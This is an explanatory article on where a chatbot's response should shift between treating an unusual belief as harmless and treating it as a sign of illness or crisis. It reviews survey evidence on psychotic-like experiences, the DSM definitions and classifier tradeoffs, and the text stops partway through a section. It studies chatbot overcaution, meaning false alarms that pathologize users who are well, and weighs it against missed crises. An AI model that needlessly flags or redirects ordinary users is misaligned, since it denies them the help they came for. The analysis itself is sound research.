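# Where a Chatbot Should Draw the Line Between Unusual Belief and Crisis

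## What counts as an unusual belief, a delusion and a crisis

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT get messages from people with beliefs that most of their neighbours would find strange. Some of these people are ill, and a few are in danger. The companies that run chatbots have to decide how much evidence of illness or danger should change a model's answers. Psychiatrists have argued about a closely related question, where odd belief ends and delusion begins, since at least the early twentieth century.

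The issue became pressing for chatbot companies in 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes widespread news reports of "AI psychosis." That November, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included delusions and suicide, and in December 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. These events give developers reason to intervene sooner, but they also have reason to hold back, because in surveys of the general population many people who never fall ill report experiences that resemble symptoms of psychosis.

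### One message, several meanings

Users in very different situations could write, "The number plates on my street have been giving me messages." One may make words out of the letters on the walk to work as a hobby, and enjoy the ones that suit the day. Another may belong to a faith whose members expect God to speak through ordinary things. A third may have slept badly since a funeral and keep noticing the dead person's initials, which will stop in a week or two. A fourth may have an illness and have felt certain for months that some office composes the plates to give them orders, and may have stopped going to work. A fifth may believe the plates have told them to attack a neighbour tonight, which is an emergency.

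*Psychotic-like experiences among university female students in Qatar*, an interview study, includes six participants who felt that special messages had reached them, mainly through social media. This had happened several times in their lives, though not regularly. Three took the messages as God's help with sadness and frustration, and one thought of Satan and jinn. One student said that after a difficult experience, a sentence in the street or on television can seem meant for you, and that most people believe such messages come from God. The researchers nevertheless classified these reports under delusions of reference, which *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, defines as the belief that events, objects or other people's gestures are signs aimed at oneself. *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), gives a nearly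 identical belief as its first example of a delusion, that people on television are sending special messages.

Jackson and Fulford argued in *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (1997) that form and content alone cannot distinguish a spiritual experience from a pathological one. They thought the difference lies in how the experience fits into the person's values and beliefs. A single message to a chatbot rarely contains much about those values and beliefs.

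### The terms

An unusual belief is one that most people around the believer do not hold. The term implies nothing about health.

A psychotic-like experience, which many papers call a "psychotic experience", is a hallucination or a delusion-like belief in someone without a psychotic disorder. A hallucination is a perception that others do not share, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Rockenschaub, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling Distress in Psychotic‐Like Experiences*, note that the field has no standard definition; one that they collect is "psychotic symptoms in the absence of illness". They count magical thinking, ideas of persecution and odd perceptions among these experiences, and describe reactions ranging from curiosity to fear. They report that roughly 8% of the general population has such experiences and that most of the experiences pass. When someone who has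 had them later develops a psychotic disorder, this is called transition.

Most writers on delusion start from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. The entry on delusion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives both definitions from the fifth edition, DSM-5. The shorter one describes "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The longer one, from the glossary, describes a false belief that rests on a wrong inference about the outside world and that the person keeps despite nearly everyone else's opinion and obvious proof to the contrary. The belief must also be "not one ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", which excludes the manual's example of an article of religious faith. Under this longer definition, a churchgoer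 who reads number plates as signs from God has no delusion if others in the congregation read signs in the same way.

The encyclopedia entry describes several criticisms of this definition. A belief could be true and still have every other mark of a delusion. For some delusions, it is unclear what would count as proof to the contrary. For example, nobody can show that a number plate was not meant for a particular person. Critics also object that the exception for culturally accepted beliefs has no theory behind it and rules out the possibility of a deluded group. The manual itself says that a delusion is sometimes hard to tell from a strongly held idea, and that the difference depends partly on how firmly the person holds the belief against contrary evidence.

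Some accounts add harm to the definition of a delusion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), which considers users who firmly believe that a chatbot is conscious and loves them, includes functional impairment, such as trouble at work, in what the DSM calls a delusion. Neither of the two DSM-5 wordings mentions impairment. It is better to leave it out, because including it would rule out by definition that someone can have a delusion and be doing well, which is disputed.

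NIMH describes psychosis as a collection of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality. They include delusions, hallucinations, incoherent speech and behaviour that does not suit the situation. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because they see it as a broader term that refers to a symptom, not a diagnosis. A label that requires only one symptom can apply to more people. Psychotic disorders, of which schizophrenia is the best known, are illnesses in which delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thought persist and cause distress or impairment.

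Mania is a disturbance of mood. *Mania*, by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison, follows the latest revision of the DSM and describes it as a distinct period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood with increased energy. It lasts at least a week, or any length of time if the person has to go to hospital. The person may need little sleep, speak so fast that others cannot interrupt, and act on impulse.

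Need for care means distress, impairment or danger that warrants help, whatever the belief is about. A crisis is narrower and means a present state in which serious harm is likely soon unless someone helps. SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance use services, similarly separates degrees of urgency in its *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025). Imminent danger requires a current risk assessment that shows an immediate likelihood of actions leading to harm to the person or others. Urgent issues do not yet look life-threatening but could worsen quickly. The R Street Institute's *Why the Differences in Mental Health Crisis Experiences Matter* notes that "mental health crisis" most often means a risk to oneself or others, and warns that focusing only on that risk can play down how differently people experience a crisis. Serious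 harm also includes nonviolent harm, so someone who has hardly slept for five nights and is giving away their savings is in a crisis too.

### How they come apart

Any of these conditions can occur without the others. Someone who thinks that aliens built the pyramids has an unusual belief but may never have had a psychotic-like experience. Someone who once heard a dead parent's voice in the kitchen has had such an experience but may hold no unusual belief about it.

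A fuller example is Simon (a pseudonym), whose case has become a standard one in the philosophy of psychiatry. Fulford (2011), in *Neuroscience and Values*, describes him as a forty-year-old American lawyer from a Baptist family whose colleagues had threatened him with legal action. After an evening of prayer, he found that candle wax had marked certain words and letters in his Bible. He took this as a direct communication from God and concluded that he was "the living son of David" with a special mission. Fulford (2022), in *Simon’s Story*, adds that the revelations went on for about 18 months, that they meant nothing to his family or friends, and that thoughts also came into his head that he did not recognise as his own. Simon had no doubts and told sceptics, "I don't get upset, because I know within myself, what I know."

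Fulford says Simon's symptoms alone suggest schizophrenia or another psychotic illness. Yet Simon won his court case and went on to a successful career. The DSM requires a decline in social or occupational functioning for schizophrenia, and Simon's work had improved, so on Fulford's reading he did not have it. This argument is sound for schizophrenia but weaker for delusional disorder, in which functioning stays largely intact. Simon's court victory and career success also came later, so a chatbot that heard from him on the night of the candle wax would have had only his certainty and his legal troubles to go on.

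Psychosis can also occur without a lasting illness. NIMH lists sleep deprivation, some prescription medicines and the misuse of alcohol or drugs among its possible causes, and says that a person can experience psychosis without ever being diagnosed with schizophrenia or any other disorder. A person who does have a psychotic disorder is not necessarily in crisis. A woman with schizophrenia may hear voices every day, see her psychiatrist once a month and be in no danger.

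Mania often occurs without psychosis. In *Comorbid Schizophrenia and Psychotic Symptoms in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, Shao, Shao and Bentall (2026) pooled 44 studies of people with bipolar disorder in a manic episode and found that 51.5% of these people had current psychosis. The figure is rough because the studies differed widely and there were signs of publication bias, but a large share of people in mania evidently have no delusions or hallucinations. A system that looked only for strange beliefs would miss many of them. It would also miss a crisis that involves no strange belief, such as that of a man who has lost his business and is planning his suicide in realistic terms.

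### Where a threshold can sit

A threshold is the strength of evidence at which a model or a classifier changes its response. A chatbot service can have thresholds in four places, and the company may set each one differently.

The most immediate threshold is in the model's own reply. Training makes the model tend to change its tone at some point, but nobody specifies that point as a number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example. A frightened user says that a vessel hovered over the house and that planes are targeting them and stealing their thoughts, and begs for help. The model acknowledges the fear and states that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, mentions the 988 crisis line, and asks which part feels most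 frightening. The evidence here is strong because the user is terrified and asks for help outright. The remark about number plates, made in passing and without fear, would be a much harder test of the threshold.

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. According to the company's October 2025 description of the updated text, models should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress", and should respond safely and with empathy to potential signs of delusion or mania. The word "potentially" sets a low bar, but an ungrounded belief must still have some possible link with distress to meet it. OpenAI also teaches its models using detailed guides to sensitive conversations, in which an isolated delusion counts as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

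A classifier is a program that scores messages or conversations for signs of risk and flags those above a cutoff. A flag can trigger a change of model, and OpenAI reports that it moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Moore and colleagues built a similar tool for research, not to police live conversations. They had a language model score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a description, such as a user's expression of suicidal thoughts. The cutoff for a match was seven for most descriptions and nine for those that concerned harm. They chose the higher cutoff to reduce wrong matches, and accepted that they would miss more true ones.

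The final step is human review. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. This is more intrusive than a change in the model's tone because a stranger reads what the user wrote.

### Four measures of a test

Imagine a classifier that checks 1,000 people, of whom 20 are in crisis. The numbers are invented.

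| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Almost three out of four flagged people are therefore not in crisis, even though the classifier looks accurate by sensitivity and specificity. If the company acts on every flag and on nothing else, it intervenes on 49 people who are not in crisis (false alarms) and fails to intervene on two who are (missed crises).

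A lower cutoff catches more of the 20 but also flags more of the 980. Engineers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and describe this as a tradeoff between the two. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, so it falls as crises become rarer, even if the classifier doesn't change.

### Two arguments

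Jackson and Fulford write that giving antipsychotic drugs to someone who has had a spiritual experience is as wrong as treating political dissidents as though they were ill, and that leaving a person who is really ill without treatment is negligent. Either claim can support an argument about where to set the threshold.

The argument for a high threshold starts from the surveys:

1. Psychotic-like experiences are common, and most of them pass without illness or lasting distress.
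2. People who write to chatbots have such experiences about as often as people in surveys, and with similar outcomes.
3. So most users who mention such an experience are not in crisis and do not need care.
4. A false alarm harms a person who is well. It pathologizes them, which means that it treats their belief or experience as a sign of illness without good grounds, and it may teach them to keep quiet.
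5. If an intervention mostly reaches people who are well, and harms them, a chatbot should intervene only on strong evidence.
6. So the threshold should be high.

The argument for a low threshold is that a chatbot might otherwise miss people who need help. NIMH states that people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before treatment, that early treatment often means better recovery, and that treatment lowers the risk of violence and suicide.

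1. Some users who mention a strange belief are in crisis or are becoming seriously ill, and their messages may look like harmless ones.
2. A missed crisis can end in death or injury, and a missed illness can go untreated for a long time.
3. A gentle reply, such as a question about how the person is sleeping and whether they feel safe, can bring some of these users closer to help.
4. The same reply costs a person who is well very little.
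5. If a miss costs far more than a false alarm, a chatbot should respond even to weak evidence.
6. So the threshold should be low.

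## How common psychotic-like experiences are and how often illness follows

The argument for a high threshold begins with the premise that psychotic-like experiences are common and usually pass without illness or lasting distress. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by surveying large samples of the public about hallucinations and delusion-like beliefs, and by following up with some of them years later to see who had become ill.

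### Hallucinations and beliefs in the World Mental Health surveys

*Psychotic Experiences in the General Population* (McGrath, Saha and colleagues, 2015) analysed data on 31,261 adults in 18 countries from the World Health Organization's World Mental Health surveys. Trained lay interviewers visited the adults at home between 2001 and 2009. Of these adults, 5.8% had ever had a psychotic-like experience, and 2.0% had had one in the 12 months before the interview.

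The interviewers asked about six kinds of experience. When someone reported one, the interviewers asked whether it had ever happened when the person was not dreaming, half-asleep or under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The researchers counted only experiences that met this condition.

| Experience | Adults who had ever had it |
|---|---|
| Any of the six | 5.8% |
| Any hallucination | 5.2% |
| Seeing things | 3.8% |
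| Hearing voices | 2.5% |
| Any delusional experience | 1.3% |
| A plot to harm or follow them | 0.7% |
| Ideas of reference, such as special messages | 0.4% |
| Thoughts put into or taken out of their mind | 0.4% |
| Control of their mind by an outside force | 0.3% |

About nine in ten people who reported any psychotic-like experience had hallucinated, and fewer than one in four had had a delusional experience. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects hallucinations. Users mostly bring beliefs to a chatbot, because their messages usually contain some claim about the world. The remark about number plates falls under ideas of reference, which one adult in 250 reported.

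The difference matters more once the people excluded from the survey's results are counted. McGrath and colleagues excluded 140 respondents who had reported experiences and said either that a doctor had attributed them to schizophrenia, psychosis or mania, or that they had taken antipsychotic drugs for them. That left 2,078 people with hallucinations and 209 with ideas of reference. If all 140 had had hallucinations, they would make up about 6% of everyone who reported hallucinations. If only half had had ideas of reference, they would make up a quarter of everyone who reported those. The half is a guess, and these counts ignore the survey's weighting. But a chatbot cannot exclude people who are already ill, and the claim that nearly everyone with such an experience is well looks much better supported for hallucinations than for ideas of reference.

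The rate also varied widely by place, from 14.9% in São Paulo to 8.6% in the United States and 1.0% in Romania. Some of this variation may be real, and some may come from how willing people are to tell a stranger that they have heard voices. McGrath and colleagues warn that people tend to underreport past experiences, and that the four questions about beliefs may have missed delusional beliefs specific to a culture.

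### Broader questions get higher rates

Surveys that ask about delusion-like beliefs in everyday language find far more of them. *Using Co-Occurrence to Evaluate Belief Coherence in a Large Non Clinical Sample* (Pechey and Halligan, 2012) reports a telephone survey of 1,000 British adults that avoided clinical vocabulary. To encourage frank answers, the survey mixed 17 delusion-like statements with 10 paranormal or religious ones and 19 about society and culture. About 39% of respondents strongly believed at least one of the delusion-like statements, and 91% believed at least one weakly, moderately or strongly. For example, 7% strongly believed that other people's words or actions held special messages for them, and 38.5% believed this to some degree. In addition, 79% held at least one paranormal belief to some degree.

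Part of the gap between 0.4% and 38.5% comes from what the survey questions count as psychotic-like. A woman may think, perhaps correctly, that her sister's pointed praise of her tidy kitchen held a message for her. A quarter of the British respondents strongly held at least one belief that psychiatrists class as bizarre, but the most common was that they were not in control of some of their actions, which anyone with a bad habit could agree with.

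Some respondents also seem to have answered loosely. About 5% agreed, at least weakly, that they were dead or did not exist. Pechey and Halligan found that 41.6% of the people who believed in reincarnation did not report believing that the soul survives death, although the question described reincarnation as the rebirth of the soul in another body. The 39% figure is therefore a better guide than the 91% to how many people hold a delusion-like belief with conviction, though it also includes some beliefs that could be interpreted innocently.

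Questionnaires about psychosis can produce equally high rates. *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, a survey of Canadian doctors in training, found that 56.7% had had at least one such experience in the past three months. Nearly all of these doctors reported suspicious thoughts. Of the whole sample, 31.9% had felt that people drop hints about them or say things with a double meaning, but only 3.6% had felt that there was a conspiracy against them, and 1.3% reached the questionnaire's cutoff for a possible psychotic disorder. Just 1.2% reported hallucination-like experiences, making suspicious thoughts about 45 times as common. In the World Mental Health surveys, hallucinations were four times as common as delusional experiences, so which type is more common evidently depends on the questions asked.

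The relevant rate for a chatbot is the one for the kind of belief the user has described. A complaint that colleagues keep making digs resembles the item that almost a third of the Canadian doctors endorsed, and it is weak evidence of illness. A claim that strangers' number plates carry personal orders is much more specific. The broad surveys are good evidence that suspicious and magical ideas are common, but they provide little evidence of how many healthy people hold a belief like the one about number plates.

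Reported rates of psychotic-like experiences also depend on how people are asked. Linscott and van Os (2013) reviewed 61 cohorts in *An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence* and found that the mode of assessment explained a significant part of the variation in rates. In a cohort study that used both self-report and clinical interviews, rates from self-report were two to three times as high as those from interviews.

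In *Incidence and Persistence of Psychotic Experiences in the General Population*, Staines, Healy and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference between self-report and interviews in the rate of new experiences. But only two of the 17 samples in that analysis used self-report, and their plausible range was zero to 4.5 new cases per 100 people a year, so the analysis could easily have missed a large difference. Describing such an experience to a chatbot in writing is closer to self-report than to an interview in which a clinician asks what the person meant.

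### How long the experiences last

Most people who have had a psychotic-like experience have had only a few. In the World Mental Health surveys, 32.2% of them reported a single episode, 31.8% reported two to five, and 6.0% reported more than 100.

Ideas of reference, such as the belief that the world is sending one messages, recurred more often than visual hallucinations. In the 12 countries for which McGrath and colleagues give this breakdown, 15.5% of people with ideas of reference had had them once and 23.1% more than 100 times. For visual hallucinations, the figures were 31.9% and 6.7%. The percentages for ideas of reference are uncertain because only 169 people answered the question, but they suggest that the reassuring pattern of a single episode is more common with hallucinations.

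Follow-up studies can check whether an experience returns without relying on lifetime memory. Linscott and van Os put the prevalence of psychotic-like experiences at 7.2%. They estimated that the experiences went away over time in about 80% of the people who had them and persisted in the rest. Staines and colleagues pooled newer studies, with 81,847 participants, and found a higher rate, with 31% of people who reported an experience reporting another within a given year. They suggest that the growing number of studies of young people may have raised the rate. In their data, 35.8% of adolescents and 28.2% of adults had a further experience, but the differences between age groups were not statistically significant.

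Compounding the 31% from year to year would underestimate how many people continue to have these experiences. It would leave 3% of the group after three years, whereas Linscott and van Os found 20%. People whose experiences have already come back once are probably more likely than others to have them again.

Staines and colleagues apply the word "persistent" to anyone who reports an experience at more than one time point, so it could include a person who heard a voice at 14 and another at 23 but had no experiences in between. Someone who reports nothing at a follow-up interview may still have had several experiences since the previous interview.

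Staines and colleagues, whose samples include the Avon birth cohort from England, report that about 2 in 100 people have a first psychotic-like experience in a given year, with rates of about 4.5 in 100 for adolescents and 1.6 in 100 for adults. Estimates of how many adolescents have ever had such experiences vary widely. Staines and colleagues cite 7–8%, while Rockenschaub and colleagues say up to a quarter report them. Di Vincenzo's conference abstract *Psychotic experiences in adolescents* (2026) describes them as typically transient in young people but as a sign of higher risk when they persist and impair functioning.

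### From an experience to a psychotic disorder

Linscott and van Os found that 7.4% of people who reported psychotic-like experiences later developed a psychotic disorder. A test that predicted a psychotic disorder for everyone who reported such experiences would have a positive predictive value of 7.4%, meaning it would be wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

Kaymaz, Drukker and colleagues (2012), in *Do subthreshold psychotic experiences predict clinical outcomes …?*, combined six cohorts from the general population, with follow-ups of 3 to 24 years. Each year, 0.56% of the people who had reported psychotic experiences at the start developed a clinical psychotic disorder, compared with 0.16% of those who had reported none. The risk was 3.5 times as high, but the difference is only four extra cases a year per 1,000 people.

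A yearly rate of 0.56% and a total of 7.4% can both be right, because small yearly risks add up. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant, the share of people who become ill within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table gives the results of this formula for the two rates from Kaymaz and colleagues.

| Years | People who reported experiences | People who reported none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% | 0.16% |
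| 3 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 12.6% | 3.8% |

At this pace the share would reach 7.4% after just under 14 years, well within the range of the follow-ups. Most psychotic disorders begin between 18 and 35, so the real risk is unlikely to stay constant, and the later rows probably overstate it for people who were already adults at the start. The agreement between the two reviews is also weaker support than it looks, because Van Os worked on both and they may draw on some of the same cohorts.

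The risk differs greatly between people, which averages of this kind don't show. Kaymaz and colleagues found that it rose with the severity and persistence of the experiences. It is higher still among people who seek help and whom specialist clinics judge to be at high risk. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* cites pooled estimates that 29% (published in 2012) or 20% (published in 2016) of such patients become ill within two years. At the yearly rate from the general population, only 1.1% of people with psychotic-like experiences would become ill in that time. The clinics' patients had already been selected in several ways, including by their own decision to ask for help, so neither group's rate can be applied to the other.

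These rates describe how often a disorder begins over the following years, not the chance that a person is in crisis on the day they mention an odd belief. A user could be years away from any illness, or could already be ill and in danger that night.

### Where new cases come from

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many future cases of psychotic disorder come from people who have reported a psychotic-like experience. The 7.2% prevalence is from Linscott and van Os, and the yearly risks are from Kaymaz and colleagues. The result is only an illustration because the studies used different samples and methods.

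| | People | Yearly risk | New cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported experiences | 7,200 | 0.56% | 40 |
| Reported none | 92,800 | 0.16% | 148 |
| Total | 100,000 | | about 189 |

About 21% of the following year's new cases come from people who reported psychotic-like experiences, so flagging everyone with such an experience would have a sensitivity of 21%. The other 79% come from people who reported none, because there are almost 13 times as many of them, though each has a much lower risk. With the lower prevalence of 5.8% from the World Mental Health surveys, the sensitivity falls to 18%.

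Kaymaz and colleagues sorted people by what they had reported at the start of each study. Many of those who later fell ill may have begun to have odd experiences after that, so the 79% does not mean that most psychotic disorders begin without warning. A chatbot that talks to someone every week might detect such a change, which a single survey would miss.

The calculation can be checked against the second Netherlands Mental Health Survey and Incidence Study (NEMESIS-2), which interviewed a representative sample of adults up to four times between 2007 and 2018. Guloksuz, Pries and colleagues (2020) used its data to estimate attributable fractions in *Association of preceding psychosis risk states and non-psychotic mental disorders*. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would disappear if people with a risk factor had the same risk as people without it, assuming the factor causes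 the illness. It is smaller than the share of cases with the risk factor, because some people with the factor would have become ill anyway.

A standard formula for the attributable fraction is *p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)], where *p* is the share of people with the risk factor and *RR* is their risk divided by the risk of people without it. With 7.2% for *p* and 3.5 for *RR*, the result is about 15%. Guloksuz and colleagues got 36.9% for a "psychosis high-risk state", with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 55.1%. Their risk factor was narrower than having any psychotic-like experience at all, and it multiplied the risk by 7.9 rather than 3.5. The two results are compatible because the interval is wide, and both estimates leave most cases unexplained by earlier psychotic symptoms.

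Mood disorders accounted for more, with an attributable fraction of 66.2%. The fraction was 18.7% for drug use disorders and 85.5% for all the earlier mental health problems together. The separate fractions add up to more than 100% because one case can have several contributing causes. The intervals are wide here too, and depression might be an early stage of the psychotic illness rather than a cause of it. Even so, these results give a developer who wants a chatbot to notice people on the way to psychosis more reason to have it watch for depression and drug problems than for strange ideas.

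The calculation is a better guide to where cases come from than to how many there are. In NEMESIS-2, Guloksuz and colleagues found 63 new cases of clinical psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a third of the 189 in the calculation. Differences in age and in what counted as a case could explain the gap. The average age in the Dutch sample was about 44, and most psychotic disorders begin earlier than that.

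### Are the experiences benign?

Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a spectrum from "benign" psychotic-like experiences to full psychotic symptoms. The low rate of transition to psychotic disorders supports the word "benign," but the results for suicide are less reassuring.

Bromet, Nock and colleagues, in *Association Between Psychotic Experiences and Subsequent Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, analyzed World Mental Health survey data from 33,370 adults in 19 countries. Of those who had had psychotic-like experiences, 28.5% had seriously thought about suicide at some point and 10.2% had attempted it. Among everyone else, the figures were 8.0% and 2.3%.

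Those figures do not show which came first, so the researchers went through each person's life year by year. They counted an experience only from the year after it began and looked at whether suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts started later. The odds of each were about three times as high after a psychotic-like experience. When the researchers adjusted for 21 mental disorders that had begun earlier, the odds were still 2.2 times as high for thoughts, 2.1 for plans and 1.9 for attempts. The link was strongest in childhood. It was also stronger in people who had had several kinds of experience, and 57.5% of those with three or more kinds had seriously considered suicide.

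Bromet and colleagues relied on adults' memories of when things happened, sometimes decades earlier, and could not study deaths by suicide. But they cite five studies that followed people forward in time and found the same association. Trauma or a family history of illness might lead to both psychotic-like experiences and suicidal thoughts, in which case the experiences would be a warning sign but not a cause.

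Psychotic-like experiences are still a weak warning sign for suicide. More than 70% of people who reported them had never seriously thought about suicide. Of the 5,106 people who had, 941 (18%) reported such experiences, a raw count similar to the 21% for new cases of psychotic disorder. A chatbot that asked about safety only after a user expressed a strange belief would miss most suicidal users. Among people who already had suicidal thoughts, psychotic-like experiences did not significantly raise the odds of a plan or an attempt. But DeVylder and colleagues, whose work Bromet and colleagues discuss, had found that such experiences were associated with more than three times the risk of an attempt in that group, so the question remains open. Either way, a user who mentions suicide needs a response to that, whatever else they believe.

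Van Os and Reininghaus (2016), in *Psychosis as a transdiagnostic and extended phenotype in the general population*, state that most people who have psychotic-like experiences also have a diagnosis of a non-psychotic disorder, usually a common one. This is a serious problem for the first premise of the argument for a high threshold, because a person whose odd belief never leads to psychosis may be depressed when they mention it and may need care for that reason.

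A second analysis of NEMESIS-2 found less overlap with other disorders than van Os and Reininghaus reported. In *What makes the psychosis ‘clinical high risk’ state risky*, Hasmi, Pries and colleagues (2021) followed 6,123 people who had not had a psychotic-like experience in the year before the study. Each year, 1.04% of them developed such experiences alone, and 0.37% developed them together with a mood, anxiety, alcohol or drug disorder. Only about a quarter of new experiences came with another disorder. The two results may differ because experiences that come with depression or anxiety last longer, and so make up a larger share of existing experiences than of new ones. Staines and colleagues report some support for this, since most of the studies they reviewed found that experiences persisted more in people who had more psychological problems at the start.

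Hasmi and colleagues conclude that the risk lies in the combination of psychotic symptoms and another disorder, not in the symptoms alone. People with both had poorer functioning, more family history of illness, a higher genetic risk for schizophrenia and more contact with health services than people with only the symptoms. These are known correlates of psychotic disorder. However, the study did not count how many people in each group later developed a psychotic disorder, so its conclusion about risk is a plausible inference.

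The premise's claim about lasting distress has the least evidence. McGrath and colleagues counted the kinds and numbers of experiences but did not measure how much they upset people. Staines and colleagues found only three studies that compared distress between people with persistent experiences and others, and in all three the persistent group was more distressed. *Markers of clinical significance and treatment-seeking of psychotic experiences in non-clinical populations* (So, Woodruff and Khaled, 2025) points out that people who never receive a diagnosis can still find their experiences upsetting and have trouble functioning because of them.

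## What separates a harmless odd belief from one that needs care

Psychologists who assess a delusion ask about more than what the person believes. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes a rating scale in which people first sum up their belief in a sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". They then answer six questions about how much they think about it, how much it upsets them, how sure they are and how far it disrupts their lives. The scale scores each answer from 0 to 4 but does not score the sentence, which is often all a chatbot receives.

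Preoccupation, distress, conviction and loss of function are possible signs that someone with an unusual belief needs care. Clinicians and researchers also look at how strange the belief is, how often the experiences happen, whether the person has lost insight, whether anything has changed recently and whether the person intends to act. Strangeness and conviction are the easiest to see in a message, but they are among the weakest signs that someone needs care.

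### Strange content and conviction

A belief is strange to the extent that people around the believer find it implausible or cannot make sense of it. A chatbot can easily see what a user believes from a message, but it seldom knows what the people around the user believe. Conviction is how sure the person is, and it shows in phrases such as "I know for a fact", though people also use such phrases for ordinary opinions, such as those about sports.

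*Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations* (Peters, Day and colleagues, 1999) compared Hare Krishnas and Druids with psychotic inpatients who had delusions. The two religious groups agreed with as many delusion-like statements as the patients did, and with as much conviction, but they were much less distressed by their beliefs and less preoccupied with them. Ordinary Christians scored no higher than people without a religion. *Social relationships and quality of life moderate distress associated with delusional ideation* (Lim, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) cites a similar result for members of another new religious movement, and suggests that good relationships and quality of life protect such believers from distress.

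Druids and patients may be less alike than their matching answers suggest. Both groups filled in the Peters Delusions Inventory. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* (Corlett and Fletcher, 2012) explains that its items ask whether it ever feels "as if" something were so, a wording chosen to suit healthy people. A Druid who sometimes feels as if a tree had a message for her could agree with the same item as a patient who takes orders from the television. The patients also had more florid symptoms overall. Still, a chatbot that went by how odd a belief was and how confidently the user stated it would have trouble telling these groups apart.

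The theme of a belief is more informative than its strangeness. The UNIQUE (Unusual Experiences Enquiry) study compared 92 people who had persistent psychotic-like experiences but no need for care with 84 patients who had a psychotic disorder and 83 people with no such experiences. *Clinical, socio-demographic and psychological characteristics in individuals with persistent psychotic experiences* (Peters, Ward and colleagues, 2016) reports the severity of each kind of experience in the first two groups, on a scale from 0 to 5.

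| Experience | Well group | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing things | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Thoughts put into their mind | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ideas of reference | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Hearing voices | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Grandiose delusions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Others can hear their thoughts | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Persecutory delusions | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The patients and the well group did not differ significantly in seeing things or in inserted thoughts, although most people would find an inserted thought stranger than a hostile neighbour. Persecutory delusions were almost absent from the well group. Ideas of reference, which include the belief about number plates, were common in both groups but more severe in the patients. The 111 studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. Persecutory ideas were consistently linked to distress, while magical thinking and grandiosity had weaker or less consistent links.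 Bizarre experiences were also linked to distress, so strangeness has some value as a marker.

Part of the gap in persecutory delusions comes from how the researchers chose the well group. They excluded anyone whose distress about the experiences left them with unmet needs, and people who think someone is out to get them are usually distressed. They also recruited about nine in ten of the group by word of mouth and through advertisements, mostly in psychic and spiritualist circles. Those circles may attract people who believe in friendly spirits more than people who feel persecuted.

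### Preoccupation and frequency

Preoccupation is how much of a person's thinking the belief takes up. The Peters inventory measures it on a scale from "hardly ever think about it" to "think about it all the time", as worded in *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*. Preoccupation scores, unlike conviction scores, separated the Hare Krishnas and Druids from the patients. A chatbot cannot judge preoccupation from one message, but it can from a long history, such as a month in which someone writes about the same neighbour every night. The history can also mislead, because a student who uses a chatbot only for a thesis on witchcraft will look preoccupied with witchcraft.

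Frequency, or how often an experience happens, can differ from how much a person dwells on it. A man may think for years about a voice he heard once, or hear one every morning and carry on with his day. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, more frequent experiences were associated with more distress. But people in UNIQUE's well group had to have experiences at least monthly to take part, and had lived with them for an average of 31 years. Their symptoms were still milder and less frequent than the patients', and Peters and colleagues suggest that relentlessness may contribute to distress. A model can ask about frequency, which users rarely mention unprompted.

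### Distress

Distress here means fear, misery or other suffering that comes with the belief or experience. Corlett and Fletcher write that the distress a belief causes, rather than the number of beliefs, distinguishes healthy odd beliefs from clinical delusions. Distress can be obvious in text, as when a user begs for help, but some frightened users write flatly or joke about their fear.

Rockenschaub and colleagues consider distress a nonspecific marker of psychological strain. Many people with distressing experiences never develop a psychotic disorder, though they may remain prone to depression or anxiety. That is a drawback for a clinic trying to predict psychosis, but it matters much less for a chatbot, because a user who is miserable for any reason may need care. The review provides weaker evidence about what causes the distress, since 87% of its studies measured everything at a single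 point in time. Strong conviction and preoccupation were also associated with distress in these studies. This is compatible with the result for Druids, because a belief may distress people less when their friends share it.

### Loss of function and insight

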